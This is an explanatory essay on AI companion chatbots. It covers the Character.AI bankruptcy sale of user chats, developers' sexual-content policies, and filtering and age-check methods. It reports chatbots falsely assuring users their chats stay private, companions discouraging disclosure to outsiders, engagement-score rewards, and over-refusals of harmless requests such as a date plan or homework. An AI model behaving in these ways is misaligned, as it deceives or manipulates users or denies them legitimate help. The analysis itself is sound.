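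Kentucky filed its own complaint on 8 January 2026. Its account of Sewell and Juliana comes from their families' lawsuits and press reports, so it is not independent evidence about how they died. The state also gathered other chats, but many are blanked out in the public copy. The complaint alleges that until late 2025 Character.AI accepted whatever date of birth a user typed in, and that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, knew the risks because Google had declined on safety grounds to release the chatbots they built there. It quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview that the fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Much of the case concerns whether the company misled families about safety and exposed children to sexual material, and the state could prove both without proving what caused either death.

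## What happens to intimate conversations

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' conversations, some of them sexual, were among the assets it could sell. An intimate message to a chatbot can remain stored for years after the roleplay ends and reach people the user has never heard of, though the user was probably thinking about the reply when they sent it.

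### Where a message goes

Suppose Dana tells Rowan, her AI companion, about a fantasy she has never told anyone, and mentions that she manages the only dental practice in her town. The provider has to store these details for Rowan to refer to them tomorrow. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers. An app may also save a summary as part of the companion's memory, so the same secret can be stored in more than one place.

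If the provider rents its model, the whole prompt also goes to the developer's computers. Other firms may supply hosting or moderation. How long each company may keep Dana's message depends on contracts she cannot see.

A person may read it too. When a classifier flags a message, a moderator may open the conversation to decide what to do, and staff may read samples of chats to rate the model's replies. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says that Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged and linked them to their chats. Some monitoring is hard to avoid, even though it makes Dana's secret less private, because a provider cannot notice a child in a sexual scene unless software or staff examine it.

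The provider may then train a model on the conversation. Character.AI trains on users' interactions, and the data may contain personal information, according to company documentation cited in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Removing names helps only a little. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, that months of detailed chats can identify someone without a name. For example, if Dana's chats mention managing the dental practice, anyone in town would know who wrote them.

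### What companions encourage people to reveal

Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI (*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, 2026). They also examined the features and privacy policies of the platforms the participants used.

Participants felt that their AI partners actively helped decide what stayed private, and some partners encouraged them to share personal details. People became more open as the relationship deepened, but some still worried that others would see their conversations or that the platform was watching. They hid their own and other people's identities, or kept the AI partner separate from the rest of their digital lives. Hiding other people's identities matters because a confession is often about somebody else as well. A user who tells an AI partner what a friend said about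 his marriage also puts the friend's secret on the platform's server.

Companions also discouraged disclosure to outsiders. Some people considering joining the study asked their AI partners first, and several then declined. If this is common, users may tell researchers and friends less while telling the provider more. The 17 interviews therefore leave out some of the people whose companions had the most influence over what they shared. The study can show that these things happen, but its sample is too small to show how often.

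Some chatbots have given false assurances about privacy. According to a Justice Department filing that Smalley describes, Character.AI's chatbot told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without explicit permission. Jones reports that a therapist character told testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

Even if the therapist character could not make a real promise, the company knew where the conversations went. It could have used ordinary software to detect questions about privacy and answer them with an accurate notice.

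### What deletion removes

Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that, after the bankruptcy filing, Character.AI reminded users they could delete their accounts or export their data. Exporting matters to people who want a record of a relationship that is ending, a need Ma and colleagues also found. Deleting an account should remove the chats from the live service, but backups may last longer, and users can't check whether other firms have deleted their copies.

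Deleting a conversation does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of values, each of which also reflects many other texts, so an engineer cannot find and erase an entry for Dana. Most single conversations probably leave little that anyone could recover, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and Jones cites a warning about this from European data protection authorities. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the conversations, which is expensive.

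US regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained an order requiring WW International and its children's weight-loss service, Kurbo, to destroy specified data about children and any models built on information collected from under-13s. Another FTC order required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy models built on its users' biometric data.

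Jones argues that the bankruptcy court should consider the same remedy for Character.AI, and points out that nobody has established whether Sewell Setzer's chats helped to train the models now for sale. The remedy would have a downside for users, because every character on the platform would have to run on a different model, and Replika's users grieved over a much smaller change.

### The breach at Muah.AI

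Hackers can also steal conversations from a provider. In September 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site that offered uncensored AI girlfriends. Have I Been Pwned, which alerts people when their details appear in stolen data, found 1.9 million email addresses in it, along with instructions that users had typed for the AI. Many of the instructions were sexual, and many described the sexual abuse of children.

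Some of the email addresses contained their owners' real names, so anyone with the file could link a person to a sexual request and blackmail them, even if the request was lawful and the person had hurt nobody. The file could also help to identify people with a sexual interest in children, although an email address doesn't prove who typed something. Changing a password doesn't make a leaked fantasy private again. If a site also kept the identity documents it used for age checks, a breach would expose more people by name.

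### The Character.AI bankruptcy

By the autumn of 2026 Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to the Justice Department filing. At least seven families had sued over suicides or damage to mental health. On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision, which can include selling what it owns.

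Character.ai began the sale with a bid from Disney, which offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The app, the models and the users' chats were still for sale. On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Three weeks later the company filed a draft sale contract that contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set for user data, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

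The states could also cite the company's privacy policy, which had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for buyers. On 27 October the office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on selling personal data. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, but Lucy Thomson took up the role on 18 November.

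On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, to open the bidding with $10 million in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the signed contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks expired on the day of the sale, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

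In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats were explicit sexual conversations with children and adults. In others, people had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, which can reveal a rough location.

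The 2.1 million figure includes only accounts whose holders gave an age under 18, so it leaves out children who said they were adults. There were more US accounts than monthly users worldwide, so millions of the accounts must belong to people who rarely or never open the app. Those people are the least likely to hear about the sale in time to delete anything.

The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, use the chats however it liked and resell them. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them. The company also wanted to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that naming it would reveal its investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge refused to let Smirks and Pangs open the auction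 on those terms (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company then identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After that, the Justice Department's office and the ombudsman dropped their objections to Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, but the states did not.

The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the models with a bid worth over $32 million, according to the company's own account, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December, the court had not yet approved either deal. It had scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8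 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month.

The states may have won their most important point before the hearing. The company now says that Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. How well this protects minors depends on how the company identifies them. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still count as an adult. The states also want to exclude chats that users wrote as minors, but the company's statement doesn't cover messages that a 19-year-old wrote at 16, or the models trained on children's chats.

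### Whether a privacy policy counts as consent to a sale

Character.AI argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It also denies that it is selling to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and histories. A company can, without contradiction, promise not to sell personal information and reserve the right to pass it to whoever buys the whole business, but users may not have understood the promise that way.

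Under US law, a user's agreement to a privacy policy can help a bankrupt company get permission to sell their data, but it does not by itself decide whether the sale is allowed. When the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell customer data that its policy had promised never to share. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that allowed a sale under certain conditions. Congress created the role of privacy ombudsman in 2005, and a court can now restrict what a bankrupt company sells. Other laws still apply, such as the ban on companies sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

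In practice, the outcome of these disputes has often depended on who the buyer is and what it promises. Thirty-three state governments objected when the electronics chain RadioShack tried to sell customer data despite a similar promise, the legal news site JD Supra reports. In 2025, the genetic testing company 23andMe found a more acceptable buyer, an institute led by its founder, which pledged extra privacy protections. Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia accepted the $305 million deal, though others still objected. Smirks and Pangs has no comparable connection with Character.AI's users. It says it will maintain the platform's privacy standards, but a company can abandon a statement in a press release much more easily than a condition in a court order.

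Even if the court approves the sale, most users probably did not give morally valid consent to it. Eskens's conditions for valid consent to sex are a useful test, although less is at stake here. The person must know the relevant facts, and these users could not have known who would own their chats or what the new owner might do with them. Some had asked the chatbot about privacy and received a false answer. Children may also lack the capacity to consent.

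Saubestre argues that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. The main objection is that many would never respond, so the buyer would pay less. That would leave less for the people owed money, who may include families suing the company. A user who missed the request could also lose a companion she loved. But the buyer could ask users when they next log in and keep all other accounts locked until a set date, then delete them. Active users would keep their characters, and the chats of people who had left long ago would not go to a company they had never heard of.

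## What developers' written rules allow and forbid

Character.AI owned the models that went up for auction with its users' chats, but many companion companies rent theirs and can sell only what the model's developer permits. If Dana's provider runs Rowan on a rented model and the developer bans erotic roleplay, every sexual scene on the app breaks the developer's rules, even if Dana consents.

Developers publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the company can suspend customers who break it. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond, and the developer uses it in training. Neither guarantees what the model will write. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, reports "significant gaps" between the rules and the models' behaviour.

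### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's current usage policy, introduced on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November. It bans depicting or requesting sex acts, content about fetishes or sexual fantasies, depictions of incest or bestiality, and "erotic chats". A user who asks for a sex scene therefore breaks the policy even if Anthropic's model, Claude, refuses to write one.

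The ban applies to people who use the Claude app, to businesses that build products on the model, and to those businesses' customers. Anthropic has programmes that give approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences looser safeguards, but the policy mentions none for companies that sell erotica. It allows tailored terms only with some government customers.

Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave in a constitution, first published in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers training good judgement to imposing strict rules. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the absence of a firm rule.

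A ban on sexual content about children meets all three tests. A ban on erotica for adults is harder to justify this way, because Claude will rarely do serious damage by writing a love scene it should have refused. The ban fits the third test better, since users could claim that any request is for a novel. Askell and Carlsmith also say that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial, legal or reputational concerns. The usage policy gives no reason for its ban on erotica, so such concerns may have played a part.

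OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Below these are instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that the model can drop when the context calls for it. In the version of 27 October 2025, the ban on erotica was a system rule, so OpenAI could lift it, for example for adults, but a companion company could not.

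| May the model produce or take part in... | Anthropic, usage policy in force from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, Model Spec of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic fiction? | No, and the policy has no exception for art | Not if explicit, except in artistic, scientific, historical, news or similar contexts |
| First-person erotic roleplay? | No | No, under the same ban on erotica |
| Non-sexual romance with an adult? | No specific ban, but a consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI | No specific ban in the rules on sexual content |
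| Sexual content about real people? | No; separate rules ban intimate images without consent and impersonation meant to mislead | No sexual deepfakes or revenge porn, even under a future adult mode |
| Simulated non-consent? | No; a separate rule bans trivialising or glorifying sexual violence | No, with the same exceptions as for erotica |
| Romance with a minor? | No specific ban on non-sexual romance; products for minors must follow extra guidelines | Not with users aged 13 to 17, under rules added in December 2025 |
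| Sexual content about minors? | No, including in fiction and roleplay | No, including when the user supplies the text |
| Any of this if a business customer asks? | Businesses cannot loosen the bans | Businesses cannot loosen the bans |

OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, in a version that *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority basically unchanged. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI still relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. On erotica, though, Anthropic's usage policy is more rigid than the Model Spec.

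### Other developers and two companion apps

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans sexually explicit content made for "pornography or sexual gratification". Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific reasons. In October 2025, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, said that the company would not provide simulated erotica.

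xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 was much more permissive. It banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but had no general ban on erotica for adults. So xAI already had rules against some of the images that Grok later posted on X.

Meta's public commitments have mostly concerned teenagers and real people, the subjects of the Reuters reports on its chatbots.

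Replika sells romantic roles to adults and restored erotic roleplay for some of them in 2023. Character.AI banned pornographic content for everyone, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Its popular personas include romantic and menacing characters, which a ban on pornography doesn't necessarily exclude.

### The distinctions behind the rules

Google's policy depends on why someone wants the content, and OpenAI's depends on the context. Both are intended to separate serious fiction from material meant only to arouse. Purpose and context are hard to judge from a short request, and a romance novel can be serious fiction and also be meant to arouse. The same work can be pornography in one setting and not in another, as in Michael Rea's example of the Marilyn Monroe photograph.

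In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train. The approved answer describes the sexual tension between the characters but leaves out explicit detail. The user plainly asked for fiction, so a request for a story is not enough to create an artistic context, but the example doesn't show what would be enough.

Anthropic's policy treats fiction differently from section to section. Its ban on impersonation exempts clearly labelled fiction, and its ban on sexualising minors expressly covers fiction and roleplay. The section on sexually explicit content does not mention fiction, so, read literally, it bans a restrained sex scene in a literary novel as well as pornography.

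A model can also narrate a love affair between two characters or play one of the lovers itself. The words may be nearly the same, and a user can often turn the first into the second by asking for "I" and "you" instead of names. But a chatbot playing a lover can continue after a narrated scene would have ended, asking about the user's day every evening. Anthropic lists erotic chats separately from depictions of sex acts but bans both, so the distinction makes no difference to an adult using Claude. It matters much more in OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

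OpenAI also distinguished between creating text and transforming it. The model could translate, summarise or correct the grammar of explicit writing that a user pasted in, as long as it added no explicit material. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the text, so editing it added little risk. Naming a book or giving a link was not enough, because the model would then have to supply the words itself.

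This exception does not cover sexual content about minors. Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version classed erotica as "sensitive" content, which the model could transform, but prohibited transforming sexual content about children. Translating or tidying such material would still produce abuse material.

### Three requests

If a novelist asked for a scene in which two characters in their forties have sex for the first time, OpenAI's October 2025 rules would let the model write the dinner, the nerves and the undressing, and imply the sex. The model could be more explicit if the context was clearly artistic, but the train example suggests that the novelist could not count on this. If she wrote the explicit part herself, the model could correct her grammar. Claude could write the same restrained version, but Anthropic's policy has no exception for art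 or editing, so Claude could neither write nor edit the explicit part.

The difference matters to the rape survivor discussed earlier, who writes a scene to control how it ends. Neither company would let its model play the attacker in an explicit scene. But OpenAI's rules would have allowed the model to edit an account she had written, and perhaps to write some of it if the artistic purpose was clear. Under Anthropic's policy, she could discuss what happened to her and how to write about it, but could not get help depicting the rape explicitly.

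In the second case, an adult asks a chatbot to be his girlfriend. Neither company's rules on sexual content forbid affection, pet names or a long-running romance. A companion company could build a romantic partner on Claude if it told users they were talking to an AI and did not use manipulative techniques that impair their decisions. It could not let that partner engage in sexual roleplay with them. If Rowan ran on Claude, Dana would be breaking Anthropic's policy too, because the policy covers the end users of other companies' products.

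This could also explain Rowan's sudden coldness. The provider may have discovered that its developer did not allow what it was selling, or the developer may have noticed the breach first. Dana would see only that Rowan had changed. The provider would still be responsible, because it could have read the policy before selling Dana the companion.

The third request is the same, but the user is 16. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (18 December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. CW Pakistan reports that under these principles ChatGPT may not act as a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend or describe physical intimacy with them, even in a story, so it must refuse this request.

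Anthropic counts everyone under 18 as a minor regardless of local law, even where the age of consent is 16. Its policy bans sexualising a minor through roleplay with the model. The policy does not specifically mention non-sexual romance with a 16-year-old, although products for minors must follow additional guidelines.

Refusing to play a teenager's partner does not mean refusing to talk about sex. OpenAI's rules allow factual answers about sex and reproduction.

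### OpenAI's adult mode and xAI's companions

OpenAI had been considering allowing erotica for some time before it announced anything. After it published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and businesses supported what the company called a "grown-up mode". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI was still considering the idea when it released a much longer, 63-page version of the Model Spec in February 2025.

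In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He presented this as part of treating adults like adults. The Model Spec that OpenAI published about two weeks later still banned erotica, but the company wrote in it that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts".

Altman's announcement left users unsure what would be allowed. One person on OpenAI's user forum had asked ChatGPT about the plan, and it answered that explicit content would never be allowed again, though a chatbot's prediction is poor evidence of what its developer intends. The same user asked what would count as erotica. The announcement could have meant explicit passages in a novel, a chatbot that plays a sexual partner and remembers earlier conversations, or both.

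OpenAI missed its December launch date for adult mode and moved it to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to improve its age prediction first. Members of the council that advises the company on well-being objected to the plan because they worried that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, and later that month shelved it without setting a new date.

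OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) argues that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a general argument for letting people direct their own AI, and a company can respect adults' choices in this way and still hold back adult mode if it cannot reliably tell who is an adult.

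OpenAI disappointed some users by shelving adult mode, but it did less harm than Replika did by removing erotic roleplay from relationships it had already sold. OpenAI's feature had never launched, so nobody lost a partner. Under Lange's account of fiduciary duties, a company has wide freedom to choose what it offers in the first place. OpenAI's mistake was announcing a launch date before it knew whether its age checks would be ready.

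xAI launched first. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app, the best known of which was Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation. An affection score rose as the user talked to her, and at a high enough level she would appear in lingerie. Replika also gives points for messages, but xAI made sexual content the prize.

OpenAI disappointed adults who wanted erotica and may have sent some of them to other services. xAI gave those adults what they wanted, but its scoring system rewarded them for becoming more involved with a character. A company could offer erotica without such a score, so arguments for letting adults have sexual conversations don't justify xAI's scoring system.

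### Whether developers should allow erotica

Adult autonomy is the simplest reason to allow sexual roleplay. Dana knows that Rowan is software, and her scenes with him are private and involve nobody else. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on every erotic conversation. However, Dana's freedom to have these scenes does not oblige any particular company to supply them, just as a bookshop need not stock erotica. The autonomy argument is stronger if the few developers with the best models all refuse, because adults then have little real choice.

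Writers also complain that a tool that will write about murder but not sex is of limited use to a novelist, since sex is an ordinary subject for novels. In the title of the forum thread about adult mode, a user accused OpenAI of "sterilizing art". The complaint is a good argument for an artistic exception and for letting a model edit what an author has written. It doesn't support adult mode as a whole, because novelists don't need a chatbot to act as their sexual partner.

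People who favour allowing sexual roleplay also argue that a ban sends users to less careful services. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post in favour of allowing erotica, points out that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. Its author had tried models with no limits at all and found it easy to go past one's own boundaries and get hurt. The breach at Muah.AI shows another danger of moving to a small, uncensored site. A large developer with good security and a reliable way to stop a scene could offer something safer.

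If large developers allowed erotic roleplay, they might draw some people away from worse services. How much weight this deserves depends on how many would move, which the surveys of companion use do not show. Large developers might also introduce erotic roleplay to many people who would never have looked for a companion app, because far more people use ChatGPT than Character.AI.

The advisers' worry about dependence is reasonable, although the main trials did not test sexual chat. A ban on explicit content is a poor way to prevent dependence. It would stop Rowan from describing sex, but not from promising never to leave, pleading with Dana to stay or messaging her when she is out with friends. A developer mainly worried about dependence would write rules about those behaviours and apply them to non-sexual companions too.

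Age is a better reason for caution. If a model refuses erotica to everyone, no age check is needed. Once adults can have it, any mistake in the age check may put a child into a sexual scene. OpenAI says its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users, and at that scale even a small error rate would affect many children. A universal ban denies erotica to adults, but it protects children whose age the company has misjudged.

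Companies also care about their reputations, and one of the Model Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A developer that sells to schools, hospitals and banks may reasonably not want to be known for erotica. This concern can explain a ban, but it isn't evidence that erotica harms anyone. A company that bans erotica for this reason should say so instead of presenting the ban as a safety measure.

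The case for permission is much stronger for fiction than for a chatbot that acts as a sexual partner. An adult novelist gains something useful from an explicit scene, and the model can write it without forming a relationship with her. A 16-year-old who gets the same scene by lying about his age has read something unsuitable, which is bad but much less serious than months of sexual roleplay with a character who claims to love him. A developer could allow explicit fiction now and withhold sexual companions until its age checks are good enough.

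## How the limits are enforced, from training to age checks

A rule against erotica affects a chatbot's replies only once a company builds it into the product. The developer can train the model to decline erotic requests. The provider can add instructions, filter messages, restrict personas, monitor conversations and suspend accounts. These safeguards use different information, so one may catch what another misses, though determined users can get round any of them some of the time. A company that wants different rules for adults and children also has to work out each user's age.

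### Training and instructions

To train a model to decline, a developer shows it examples of requests with suitable replies and rewards it for producing similar replies. The finished model is likely to refuse prompts that resemble cases where training favoured refusing, but it does not check requests against a list. Developers can also train a model to redirect, for example by writing a tender scene instead of an explicit one.

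Because the prompt includes the conversation so far, the model can treat a question about painful sex differently from a request for a sex scene. But its mistakes are hard to predict. It may continue a story that moves gradually towards sex because the story never resembles the blunt requests covered in training, and it may refuse a medical question that does resemble them.

Refusals also vary by chance, since the software picks each word partly at random. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt about anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 repeat runs, though it had not refused it before. The researchers suggest that models may be less consistent when a request is close to the limit of what the moderation system allows. Someone who asks about a sensitive subject could therefore get an answer one day and a refusal the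 next, even if the policy has not changed.

Changing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model. Dana's provider could add a line telling the model not to describe sex, and it would apply from her next message. But the model may still follow Rowan's persona and months of flirtatious history instead. Nomi told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that it had added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual exploitation. Such instructions are worth adding, but a provider also needs checks that work even when the model ignores them.

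### Classifiers on messages and replies

A provider can run one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. If a score passes a threshold, other software blocks the text, shows a warning or takes another step. Chai sent flagged messages to a different model, which it had trained to say that the message was inappropriate. Input checks can stop a request before the companion writes anything. Providers also need output checks because some companions start sexual scenes that nobody requested.

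The crudest input check is a list of banned words. It blocks a nurse's question that contains one of them and lets through a sexual invitation that doesn't. A language model can classify messages better because it uses the surrounding messages as context, but running one on every message costs more.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had 20 language models label each of 2,123 real Replika conversations with one of eight kinds of harm or none. Sexual behaviour was among the easiest kinds to recognise. When the models applied that label, 19 of the 20 were right at least 80% of the time, and the best was right 98% of the time. These figures do not count the sexual conversations that the models missed.

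Ren and colleagues counted sexual conversations that users enjoyed as well as unwanted ones. Liao and colleagues tested for sexual misconduct, which often depends on whether the user objected, and scores were much lower. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, scored highest with 76 out of 100, while the classifier the researchers had trained for the task scored 64. The two studies used different measures and conversations, so the gap between their scores is only suggestive. But it makes sense that software would detect sexual language more easily than misconduct. A provider that bans all sexual content therefore has an easier job than one that allows wanted scenes and tries to stop unwanted ones.

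A classifier may also do worse on real users' conversations than in its developer's tests. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on simulated conversations. It scored 77 at separating safe replies from unsafe ones in similar conversations, but 42 and 59 on two collections of real ones.

### Missed content and wrongly blocked content

A filter can miss sexual content that it should block, or block something it should allow, such as sex education or a survivor's account of abuse. Suppose a classifier scores four messages from 0 to 100 for sexual content:

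- an explicit sex scene scores 95;
- a survivor's account of a rape scores 70;
- a coded sexual invitation scores 50;
- a question about contraception scores 40.

If the provider blocks everything that scores above 80, it stops the explicit scene but misses the invitation. Lowering the threshold to 45 blocks the invitation, but also the survivor's message. Lowering it to 35 blocks the question about contraception too. No threshold can block the invitation without also blocking the survivor's message, because the classifier scored her message as more sexual. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the provider needs a better classifier to reduce both.

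The models that Ren and colleagues tested varied widely in how often they wrongly flagged harmless conversations. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of 465 (90%). A small Qwen model flagged only 3%, but it sorted just 53% of all conversations correctly. These false-alarm rates are probably higher than a provider would see in ordinary use, because the researchers picked conversations that at least four of six models had already flagged, and all six were among the 20 tested. The harmless conversations were therefore unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. One was an adventure story in which a man drags the user's character away.

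*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT through an account registered to a child. ChatGPT let through some suggestive text that avoided explicit terms, but it also refused harmless questions such as anatomy homework. Another AI model had written the original prompts, so the test cannot show how often real children would encounter either problem.

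A book's reputation can also mislead a model. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their replies about restricted books, although only about 60–70% of those books contain any. The researchers conclude that the models associate restriction with sex too strongly. Since many challenges to books in the United States concern LGBTQ+ themes, a model may warn of sexual content in a novel that has gay characters but no sex.

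The right threshold depends on who is using the product. A sexual reply to a 13-year-old is much worse than a refusal to help with her biology homework. For an adult on a service that allows erotica, blocking a survivor's account of abuse may do more harm than letting through an explicit scene. A company can also reduce the harm from mistaken flags by changing what happens after a flag. Ersoz and colleagues recommend giving an age-appropriate answer, where possible, instead of a flat refusal.

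### Personas, conversations and accounts

A provider can review a persona's name, description, greeting and any picture before anyone talks to it, and then publish, hide or delete the persona. Nomi said that it blocked descriptions that suggested a minor, and that it did not let users share characters or upload pictures for a companion to resemble. Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search if its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children.

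These checks can miss a character with a harmless description that turns sexual in conversation, or hide a harmless character with an alarming name. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a persona called Bestie Epstein, modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later took it down, but this failure is harder to excuse because a search for the name could have found the persona much earlier.

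Monitoring a whole conversation can reveal patterns that no single message shows, such as a user changing the subject five times. In Liao and colleagues' seven-turn tests, 44% of the conversations that became unsafe did so only after the third turn. Software that detects such a pattern can interrupt, show a notice or send the chat to a moderator. It can also mistake a tragic story for a user in distress, or miss real distress within a story. Users lose some privacy because the company has to examine more of what they write.

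The eSafety Commissioner asked four companion companies whether they used sentiment analysis, which judges whether text is positive or negative in tone, and none did. Chai called it a "technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said the company tried to classify the user's intent instead. The objection is reasonable, since tone doesn't reliably show whether a message is harmful. A grooming message may be cheerful, for example. But judging intent is difficult too, and Chai described the error rates of its tools only as high, medium or low.

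Companies use software flags and reports from other users to decide when to warn a user or suspend or ban an account. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports of pornography as breaches of its terms, and Chai confirmed 504. If a provider banned Dana because of a classifier's mistake, she would lose Rowan and their history, so she should be able to appeal to a person. Bans have much less effect on users who can open another account within an hour.

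### How models respond to romantic and sexual requests

An early comparison, *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025), shows how much developers' choices mattered. In April and May 2025, Lai gave four models 20 roleplay prompts, many of which asked them to play a girlfriend called Amy. The prompts ranged from watching a sunset together to graphic sex, with five at each of four levels. Lai scored replies from 0, for a complete refusal, to 4, for describing or strongly implying sexual activity.

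Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 prompts, even a request to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o joined in with romance but steered away from sex as the prompts became more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote romantic and suggestive scenes, gave mixed responses to explicit prompts and refused all five graphic ones. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. It sometimes promised to keep things respectful and then described undressing the user in the same reply. On one mildly suggestive prompt, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4.

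Lai sees these differences as evidence that AI companies lack common ethical standards. But companies can reasonably choose different limits. DeepSeek's contradictions are harder to defend, because a user couldn't tell what its limit was. The study is small, and Lai cites one DeepSeek reply as an example of explicit engagement but elsewhere gives it a score of 1, which means a polite refusal. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

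Later tests covered more than explicit content. *INTIMA* (2025) tested how four models responded to people who treated them as companions. On prompts about relationships and intimacy, Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person and to direct the user towards human relationships. When o3-mini set boundaries, it tended to suggest professional support or other people. Models can decline to be someone's partner in different ways, and a lonely user might find some ways much kinder than others.

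Newer models also have different weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall rate of unsafe behaviour among the ten models that Liao and colleagues tested, averaging 3.8% across conversation lengths. But its rate was 27% in tests of infidelity, such as declaring love for someone else while playing the user's partner. A developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably without teaching it much about how to behave in a romance.

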